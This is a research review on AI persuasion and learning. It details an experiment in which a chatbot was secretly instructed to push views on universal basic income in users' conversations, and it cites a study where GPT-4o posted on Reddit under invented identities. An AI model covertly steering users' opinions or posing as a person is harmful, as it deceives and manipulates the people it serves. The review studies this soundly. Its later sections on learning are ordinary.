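| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income | Impressions of autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Impressions of autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Open argument against the participant's view of universal basic income |

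The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences on universal basic income (UBI) when the conversation turned to jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, taking the side the participant didn't hold. It could do this at most once per conversation, and was not to mention UBI if there was no opening.

Velez and colleagues picked UBI to give the chatbot a good chance of changing people's views. Politicians seldom discuss it, so few people have firm opinions, and ordinary questions about work and money lead to it easily. Both models on the platform were also able to change opinions about UBI. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about it moved opinions by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other.

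Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions on universal basic income by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On the hypothetical ballot, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Seven weekly surveys, each with one question about the policy, showed no sign of the effect growing over time.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered UBI at least once. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks. The chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

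### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The hidden argument had so few openings that it may have failed only because few people heard it. Velez and colleagues tested this by estimating the complier average causal effect, which here is the effect on people who heard the argument because the lottery put them in the stealth group.

Among people who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is less than 60% because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without clearly taking that side. Suppose the hidden instruction had no effect on the other 49%. Then:

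0.034 = 0.51 × (effect on compliers) + 0.49 × 0

effect on compliers = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.14 SD. On the five-point scale, the estimate amounts to about 0.09 points.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. One, called monotonicity, is that anyone who would have heard the argument from the ordinary chatbot would also have heard it from the instructed one. This is easy to accept, because only about 1% of the people with the ordinary chatbot heard such an argument.

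The other assumption, the exclusion restriction, is less secure. It holds that the hidden instruction changed opinions only by producing a conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. But some people heard only a hedged mention of UBI, which may have changed their opinions slightly, and the instruction might also have slanted answers about welfare or automation that never named UBI. If either pushed opinions in the chatbot's direction, part of the 0.034 SD came from people whom the calculation counts as unaffected, and the true effect on compliers is below 0.07 SD.

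If the stealth group moved less only because many of its members never heard the hidden argument, those who did hear it would have moved about as far as people in the open conversation. The group as a whole would then have moved by about 0.18 SD (the 0.51 share who heard the argument times the 0.36 SD shift in the open conversation). It moved by 0.034 SD, and the upper end of the confidence interval is only 0.07. The gap between the open and stealth groups is about tenfold, and people not hearing the argument explains roughly a factor of two. The remaining factor of five must come from something else, such as how the argument was made or how long before the survey people heard it.

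The hidden argument was brief. The sentences naming UBI came to 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one, and they appeared while the person was trying to do something else. The survey experiments that produce large effects, including those of Hackenburg and colleagues, use long exchanges full of facts about a single issue.

Timing probably matters too. Researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but someone in the stealth group might have heard the argument a month before the final survey. Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of respondents whose conversations offered an opening to raise UBI within a day of that survey. Among them, the estimated effect on compliers was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure but only two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. People who discuss money the day before a survey may differ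 from others, and the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle to persuasion, since a chatbot with a concealed motive still changed attitudes when people discussed the relevant subject. Before the UBI study began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The researchers secretly instructed it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. About 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, and the difference was no longer detectable by the final survey, nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction.

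Velez and colleagues also point out that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion had more persuasive conversations, but their views changed no more than other people's. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if every such conversation added the same amount, the first group's views should have shifted only about 0.03 SD more than the second's, and the study had far too few people to detect a difference that small.

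### What users noticed

A company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot argue more often or at greater length, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, the stealth group rated the platform 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to continue using it, by 0.11 SD each. These differences are small, but more than three times as large as the change in opinion about UBI.

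The stealth group didn't send detectably fewer messages during the eight weeks. However, they were paid to use the platform, so this is weak evidence of whether paying customers would leave.

People noticed the open argument far more. Compared with the chat about autumn, they rated it 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher for bias. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company has to choose between hiding its persuasion and making it effective. They add that even hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could look for it by sending the chatbot the same questions every week.

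### How often people bring up politics

Users can bring up politics without a chatbot steering the conversation there, but few do, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations from one week in September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives much higher figures for Election Day. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from public collections, including WildChat and ShareChat, which consists of conversations that users chose to publish.

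| Conversations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, US, a week in September 2026 | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, US, a week in September 2026 | Concerns elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, US, a week in September 2026 | Asks whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 | Touches on politics | about 10% |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 | Concerns elections or voting | more than 5% |
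| The UBI experiment, August to September 2026 | Concerns the midterm elections | 0.7% |
| WildChat, 2023 to 2025 | Includes a political message from the user | 3.3% |
| ShareChat, 2023 to 2025 | Includes a political message from the user | 18.7% |

Much of the variation comes from how "political" is defined. Zu counts a request for help with an immigration form as political, and the classifier tended to include borderline cases. ShareChat's figure is high partly because people like to publish their more interesting conversations. None of the public collections is a representative sample of AI users.

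Most of the political requests leave little obvious room for persuasion. In Zu's data, 64.7% of political messages were requests for information or an explanation, and 9.4% were opinions or arguments. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses data Anthropic released for April and May 2026, found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

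These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever discuss an election with a chatbot must be higher. If everyone had ten conversations a week and election questions were spread evenly across users, a 0.51% share would mean that about 18% of people had at least one conversation about elections or voting within four weeks. The real proportion is probably lower, because a few enthusiasts ask many of the questions.

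Velez and colleagues think those enthusiasts are poor targets because people who follow politics closely are the hardest to persuade. This is probably right for a presidential race, but Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Someone who has never heard of either candidate for a judgeship has few opinions to defend and asks because they want an answer, which makes both steps of persuasion easy.

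If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, a chatbot that chose its facts selectively could influence even someone who only asks where the candidates stand.

### The reply from those who worry about persuasion

Someone who takes the survey experiments seriously can accept everything Velez and colleagues found and still doubt that it settles the matter, because they tested only one issue and one restrained instruction. The chatbot could spend a sentence or two on UBI and then had to drop the subject. The models also had not been trained to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training can make a model more persuasive. A company could give its chatbot a less restrained instruction, train it to persuade, and have it draw on slanted sources when people search for news.

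The choice of issue probably favours the sceptics' case less than it seems, because Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, where people have already heard the arguments. The restrained instruction is a more serious limitation. It made sense for testing persuasion that nobody notices, but companies might accept some complaints in exchange for influence, and users who depend on a chatbot for work may not leave over a few irritating remarks.

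The participants were also unusual. They knew they were in a study, and the consent form warned that they might see persuasive information, which could have put them on guard. But they were also paid for ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to bring up UBI than it would have had with people who use AI only occasionally. The sample was more Democratic than the electorate and more engaged, with 83% having voted in 2024, compared with 72% of everyone on the voter files. It's hard to say which of these differences matters most, or whether together they made the effect look too small or too large.

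Chatbots are also becoming a more common source of voting information. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at less than 0.5% of use for most of that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. These figures cover all of Anthropic's products rather than American conversations with Claude, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5% on Election Day in 2026. In a cleaner comparison, Free Systems looked at the eight states with enough data that held primaries in May 2026. Politics took up about 20% more of their Claude conversations than the trend in 22 states with later primaries would predict. The increase was only 0.1 percentage points, but it shows that elections lead people to ask chatbots political questions.

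Some of these users want advice as well as information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to stop a Republican from advancing in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. The anecdote can't show how common such advice is or whether the voter followed it, but it does show that a chatbot can recommend a candidate without a hidden instruction to do so.

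Finally, a small average effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Free Systems compares politics on chatbots with politics on Facebook, where many people worried about its influence even though it made up only about 6% of what users saw. Velez and colleagues concede that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. They also note that 0.034 SD is similar to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate, and campaigns spend heavily on advertisements.

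### How commentators interpret the gap

Several writers have tried to explain why chatbots persuade people in survey experiments but have no visible effect elsewhere. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that chatbots can persuade people, but thinks getting their attention is harder. This matches what Chen and colleagues found with their advertisements, though it applies less well to a chatbot that already has someone's attention. The complier calculation is more informative in that case.

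*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for evidence in the midterms. One campaign that sent chatbot messages to voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At most about 3 in every 1,000 voters it messaged therefore had a long exchange, which supports Simon's point about attention.

Tadepalli's argument from the election results is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans did worse than the polls predicted. But nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements also weren't conversations, so their failure is weak evidence about whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views.

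Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a more uncertain conclusion. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, giving more weight to its apparently modest influence in the world than to the experiments. But Linch suspects that experiments underestimate what the models can do, because researchers must behave ethically. In one covert study, researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post replies on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. The model's accounts, some with invented identities, changed more minds than about 98% of human users. The people it replied to were neither taking a survey nor being paid, but they had come to the forum asking for counterarguments, so the study did not face the problem of attention that Simon describes.

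### Which result would change each side's mind

The two sides make different predictions about a trial that nobody has run. Researchers would recruit people who already use a chatbot to prepare for an election, without paying them to use it, and randomly vary whether it favoured one side of an obscure ballot measure. A model trained to persuade could argue at whatever length users would tolerate. If votes moved by several percentage points, that would be a reason to doubt that ordinary use changes few views, especially if users did not notice that the chatbot favoured a side.

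People who worry about persuasion would have reason to reconsider if most users in a trial discussed the ballot measure with the chatbot and the results still ruled out a shift of even 1 point. Velez and colleagues' results don't rule that out, because their estimate for the hypothetical ballot is 1 point and the interval extends to 3.7. Narrowing the interval enough would take several times as many participants. Such a trial would also be hard to justify on a real ballot measure, because the researchers might change the outcome if the chatbot persuaded people. A mock ballot would avoid that risk, but few people would have a reason to ask a chatbot about it.

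## The case that AI weakens learning and effort

A chatbot can affect a student by doing work the student would otherwise have done, even if it changes none of their opinions. A correct and complete answer may harm learning the most, because it leaves the student nothing to work out.

### Doing well with AI and doing well without it

Teachers could once treat good homework as a rough sign of learning, since most pupils who handed in correct solutions had worked them out. As Fan notes, psychologists already distinguished performance, which is how well someone does a task while practising it, from learning, which lasts after a delay and carries over to new conditions. Chatbots can make the gap between the two very wide.

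The mechanism most researchers propose is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. People have long done this with written notes and calculators, and it is often sensible. It reduces learning only when people hand over the work they would have learned from. A physics student who uses a calculator for long division misses little physics, but one who asks a chatbot which equation applies may not learn what the exercise was meant to teach. Fan connects this to what psychologists call desirable difficulties, such as recalling a fact or finding one's own mistake, which make practice feel slow but often make the learning last longer. A chatbot that removes these difficulties could make practice more pleasant but less useful.

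The claim that AI "weakens" learning could mean that students end up less able than they were before, or less able than ordinary practice would have made them. Nearly all the evidence concerns the second, weaker claim. In that sense, AI can weaken a student's learning even if the student improves while using it, because classmates without it may improve more.

### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

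*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which ran in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. It consisted of four 90-minute sessions in about fifty mathematics classes. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to get the practice answers right by any means.

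The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only notes and a textbook. Another had a plain chat program running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The third had GPT-4 with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. For each problem, this version also received the correct answer and a teacher-written list of common mistakes. The school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, so assigning whole classes was much like assigning individual students. The main analysis covers 839 students and leaves out honours classes, which the school had not filled at random.

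| Help during practice | Students | Practice score (of 100) | Exam score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 320 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 242 | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT-4 with teacher-designed hints | 277 | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

The 17% loss is 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. It looks larger as a percentage because the exam was hard and students without AI averaged only 32. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to about 10.

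The hints prevented the loss but didn't raise exam scores. Students who had them more than doubled their practice scores, but the results rule out an exam improvement of more than about 2 points.

Plain GPT-4 was often wrong, so it might have taught students bad methods. Bastani and colleagues measured its accuracy by asking it "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time. On problems where its reasoning often went wrong, students with plain GPT-4 did much worse in practice but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. This suggests that they copied answers without reading the solutions, and so didn't learn the false methods. Arithmetic errors, which students could have caught, also lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did. Afterwards, students with plain GPT-4 did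 not think they had learned less than the others.

Only the version with hints contained the correct solutions, so the trial can't fully separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy. The exam also came straight after practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered weeks later.

### Skipping as a measure of effort

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) avoided wrong answers by giving GPT-5, a newer model, the solution to every problem in advance. They wanted to know whether people who have used AI try less hard, as well as whether they know less.

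Liu and colleagues measured effort by whether people skipped problems. They paid Americans a flat fee to solve fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so they lost nothing by guessing. Someone who skipped gave up a chance of being right just to save a little time and effort. The researchers treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. This is probably too strong, since someone who has practised less will find the problem harder and so have more reason to skip it.

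The first experiment had 354 participants. Some worked on 12 problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they did three more problems alone. The control group did all 15 without help. On the last three, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

Part of that difference came from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People with AI could pass this test by copying, so the rule removed the weakest people from the control group but not from the AI group. Together with a simple attention check, it excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI.

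Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a second experiment. Everyone started with a short test without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, so that both groups would lose something before the final problems. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | Recruited | Analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
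|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions with a fairer exclusion rule | 667 | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

With the fairer rule, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the researchers could no longer distinguish the gap in skipping from chance. The case that AI reduces persistence therefore depends heavily on the reading experiment. Five practice questions are unlikely to make an adult much better at reading, so a loss of effort explains the lower scores better than a loss of practice does. But the 8% skip rate amounts to only about 20 questions in the whole AI group, and the researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

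In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, and the 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. The control group also worked without AI but solved only 77%, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. Existing differences in skill or motivation could also account for some of the low scores among people who asked for answers.

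Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes ordinary work feel slow. The participants may simply have been annoyed at losing a useful tool halfway through a task, and their pay didn't depend on finishing it properly. The control group's sidebar had been nearly useless, so losing it would not have had the same effect. A test the next day could help distinguish a passing mood from a lasting change, but all three experiments ended within about fifteen minutes.

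Brain recordings are another way to study effort. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to study 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing and more trouble recalling their own arguments afterwards. The sample was small, as Liu and colleagues point out, and only 18 people took part in the final session, in which some switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided. Someone who has a chatbot write an essay is also doing less of the writing, so lower brain activity at the time is unsurprising and is not evidence of lasting harm.

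### Programmers learning a new tool

Experienced workers also have to learn new things, often while trying to finish a job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. All were new to Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution to either task. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

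The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower than those without it, a difference of 0.74 SD. The sample was small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The programmers with AI didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But they all completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

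The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Having to fix errors is a good example of a desirable difficulty. The gap matters in practice because people who supervise AI-written code need to find its mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns of behaviour. Programmers who had the assistant write or repair their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. Understanding the code took little extra time: the seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for the four who delegated everything. However, each group had only two to seven people, and the programmers chose their own approach. The researchers had also told everyone to work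 as fast as possible, which probably encouraged delegation.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on the first recruitment website they tried, 35% of participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another website and recorded people's screens. This is a problem for online research in general, because when members of a control group secretly use AI, the groups become more alike and the measured effect usually shrinks. Liu and colleagues only asked their control groups not to use AI, so their experiments may underestimate the harm.

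### An AI tutor in university courses

A student may respond differently to AI over a whole term than in a single session. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial that the University of Maryland ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The tutor used GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials the instructor selected. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to guide students towards an answer.

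The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would offer the tutor. They then compared all the students in classes with and without the tutor, including those who never opened it, because a tutor can affect people who don't use it. For example, if students with the tutor stop posting questions on the class discussion board, a classmate who avoids AI has fewer questions and answers to read. A comparison of whole classes would include this harm. Giving the tutor to a random half of each class and comparing the halves would have missed it, because both would have had the same emptier board.

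Final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses they were 0.29 SD lower, but that estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD, and students were active on the course website on fewer days. Homework scores were no better, and possibly worse. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

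These results fit displacement, in which students use the tutor instead of studying in other ways. Students sought information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests to the tutor, and asked for feedback on their own work in only 0.7%. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than classmates who didn't to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. Some displacement is harmless, such as asking the tutor for a deadline instead of looking it up. But the measure of participation includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, and a student who does fewer of these may well learn less and also lose marks directly.

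The trial is much smaller than 2,379 students would suggest, because the lottery had only 30 tickets. If a few strict graders happened to get the tutor, hundreds of students would receive lower grades together. A standard formula gives a sense of the loss of information:

effective number of students = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

n is the number of students, m is the number per instructor, and ρ is the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors rather than among one instructor's students. There were about 79 students per instructor. If ρ were 0.1, the trial would provide about as much information as one that assigned 270 students individually. Comparing instructors within similar courses reduces the problem but can't remove differences in how strictly instructors mark.

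Grades are also a doubtful measure of learning here. The instructors knew whether their students had the tutor, and any who suspected students of relying on it might have marked more harshly or set more in-class exams. An instructor who grades on a curve could have hidden a loss by giving the usual number of As to a class that had learned less. Participation also depends on instructors, who decide how many online activities to set.

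Students in the other sections could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own. The trial therefore estimates the effect of adding an official tutor to university courses where AI is already common, but it doesn't compare studying with AI to studying without it.

### Comparing problems instead of students

Nobody can randomly withhold ChatGPT from a generation of students. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, instead compared two types of problem on ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, in the quasi-experiment that Fan describes. Some of the researchers work for its publisher, McGraw Hill. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. That is much harder with a problem that involves reading a graph and moving points around on the screen. The researchers used ten years of records to estimate:

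effect of AI = change in time spent on word problems − change in time spent on graph problems

If students had become busier, weaker or less interested in mathematics, their results on both types of problem should have changed, and the subtraction would remove most of that change. The method also avoids selection bias, because the researchers never compare people who use AI with people who don't.

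In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. It did not change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots.

Older students probably didn't just get quicker at solving word problems. The researchers tested this with a separate set of placement exams, which colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Relative response times on word problems fell by 12% when nobody supervised the exam but didn't change under supervision.

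To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had inserted at random into supervised exams. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). A fall of that size would, for example, lower the share of correct answers from 70% to about 64%. By the same calculation, the odds rose by 85% on unsupervised exams.

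The design can still fail if something other than AI affected word problems but not graph problems. For example, students whose reading was weaker after the pandemic would struggle more with word problems even under supervision. But poor reading would not make them faster only when unsupervised. The evidence that students use AI on these problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they remember less because of it. Study times and exam results also come from separate datasets, so the researchers can't check whether the students who worked faster also remembered less.

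### Thirty months in a Chinese county

The largest estimates of harm come from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which uses homework and exam records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a county in central China. In June 2025, the county's education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI, and around 80% had already used it.

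Suppose a pupil started in September 2024. The researchers look at how that pupil's exam scores changed from August onwards, and subtract the change over the same months among pupils who never started:

effect = (adopters' score now − their score just before starting) − (non-adopters' change over the same months)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups, so it wouldn't matter if pupils who took up AI had always been weaker or lazier than the rest. But it assumes that the two groups would have kept changing at the same rate if nobody had taken up AI.

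Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished each assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Among pupils who had started at least two years earlier, scores were 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

Strömberg and colleagues have good evidence that AI did not merely attract pupils who were already struggling. Before future users started using AI, their exam scores were almost the same as those of pupils who never did, and the two groups' scores moved together. Pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

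Even if pupils had similar scores before some of them started using AI, something else may have changed at the time they started. A pupil who loses interest in school in October may start using AI for homework that month, and would have done worse in exams anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI ever had a drop as large as 20% over six months. Most pupils were still not using AI in 2022 and 2023, so if loss of interest often caused such drops, many of these pupils should have had one. This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to loss of interest, though loss of interest could still explain part of it.

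Another concern is that pupils reported their starting dates afterwards. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered, but nobody knows how many did. Some of the dates are hard to believe. One group reported starting in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers estimate that these pupils had lost roughly 25% by early 2023. It is unclear what tool could have done so much of their homework then.

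The effect is also surprisingly large. A 20% fall equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), partly because averaging several subjects makes pupils' scores more alike. In mathematics alone, the fall was 22%, or 0.84 SD. Bastani and colleagues found a similar percentage fall in Turkey, but it equalled only 0.2 SD. The Chinese pupils spent only two to three hours less on homework each week, about 5% or 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils who outsource their homework may also outsource other schoolwork and get less out of lessons. This explanation is plausible, but the result needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on its size.

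Most of the loss was among pupils who rushed their homework. Of pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost all non-users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about equally well in exams. *The 50 Percent Problem* reports that Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, took this to mean that AI is not the real problem, since students who study for the same length of time do at least as well with it. The essay replies that holding study time constant removes the main finding, because AI itself shortens the time students spend on homework.

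The essay is right that this comparison can't measure AI's total effect. The comparison does suggest that pupils learn less because they practise less, rather than because AI makes an hour of practice less useful. The essay also overstates how common the problem was by claiming that half of all pupils had handed over their homework completely. The 50% figure applies only to those who had used AI for more than five months. And because pupils decided for themselves how long to spend on homework, nobody knows whether requiring a full hour from those who spent less would restore their scores.

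## The case that AI helps people learn, and why the trials disagree

If the Chinese pupils learned less mainly because they rushed their homework, AI should harm students less when they can't finish early, and it might even help them. Contractor and Reyes came closest to testing this, at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. They gave all 211 students 35 minutes to study, with or without AI, and most used nearly all of that time.

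### Thirty-five minutes with ordinary ChatGPT

The researchers advertised "a study on learning" and didn't mention AI. They randomly assigned each student to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most students knew little about their topic beforehand, and the average score on a short initial test was about 30%.

All students could read an introductory text and search the web while they studied the topic and wrote their essays. Students in the AI group could also use any chatbot, and had a ChatGPT account already open on their screens, running GPT-4o with no special instructions to act as a tutor. Each correct test answer and each essay point earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, so students had a reason to learn the material as well as write a good essay.

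The study session raised the control group's test score from 31% to 56%, so the extra 7.2 points with AI meant a gain about 28% larger from the same amount of time. In standard deviations, with approximate 95% confidence intervals, the effects of access were:

| Outcome | First session | A week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted test | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.53) | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.44) |
| Essay quality | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.63), written with AI allowed | 0.24 (−0.03 to 0.51) |

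Both of the later results just miss the usual 5% threshold. They are compatible with a large lasting gain and also with none.

The first essay can't show what anyone learned, because software classed 29% of the AI group's text as machine-written, compared with 7% of the control group's. In the essays written a week later, the software found almost no machine-written text in either group, and the AI group's essays were still somewhat better, especially in their use of evidence. This fits the test results, since a student who remembers more facts has more evidence to use.

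Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit that they had used outside help on the test. Leaving out everyone who admitted it lowers the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. The lower figure may be too low, because this removes more students from the AI group and makes the two groups less comparable. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. They found no cheating in the second session.

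Students allowed to use AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task slightly more. They didn't think they knew more than the control group did. The measured effect of AI on the second test was 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0, while those who had worked without it thought it would have raised their score by 25.5.

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model in which AI acts as both a tutor and a ghostwriter. Tutoring helps students learn more from each hour of reading. With ghostwriting, a student's own work no longer improves the essay, so the student does less of it and learns less. Students will delegate the essay if they place little value on the knowledge or can get a very good essay from the AI. In this trial, the benefit from tutoring was larger on average than the loss from ghostwriting, but the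 model predicts that students who delegate will lose their advantage once they no longer have the AI.

To check this, a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they had used it. The differences from the control group, in SDs, were:

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test, first session | Test, a week later | Essay, first session | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
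| Explaining and giving feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Doing the work | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The bottom row matches what the model predicts, but it describes only seven students, and a language model that sorted the same conversations put 18 in that group. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and the seven knew more than the others at the start. They got 43% correct on the first test, compared with about 27% for those who asked for explanations. The middle row doesn't fit a simple warning against letting AI write, because these 20 students had it do some of the writing and still did at least as well on both tests as those who only asked for explanations.

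### Six weeks of English lessons in Nigeria

Teachers can also decide how students use the chatbot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school programme for pupils aged about 15 at nine state schools in Benin City. About half of the eligible pupils volunteered, and a lottery decided which of them could attend. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024. Pupils worked in pairs in computer rooms, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

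Each session covered a topic from the English curriculum and began with a prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. Teachers kept pupils on task but didn't teach. Despite power cuts and failing internet connections, pupils who won the lottery scored 0.24 SD higher on an English test at the end of the programme and 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material. The second result is reassuring because the researchers didn't write the exam to match their programme.

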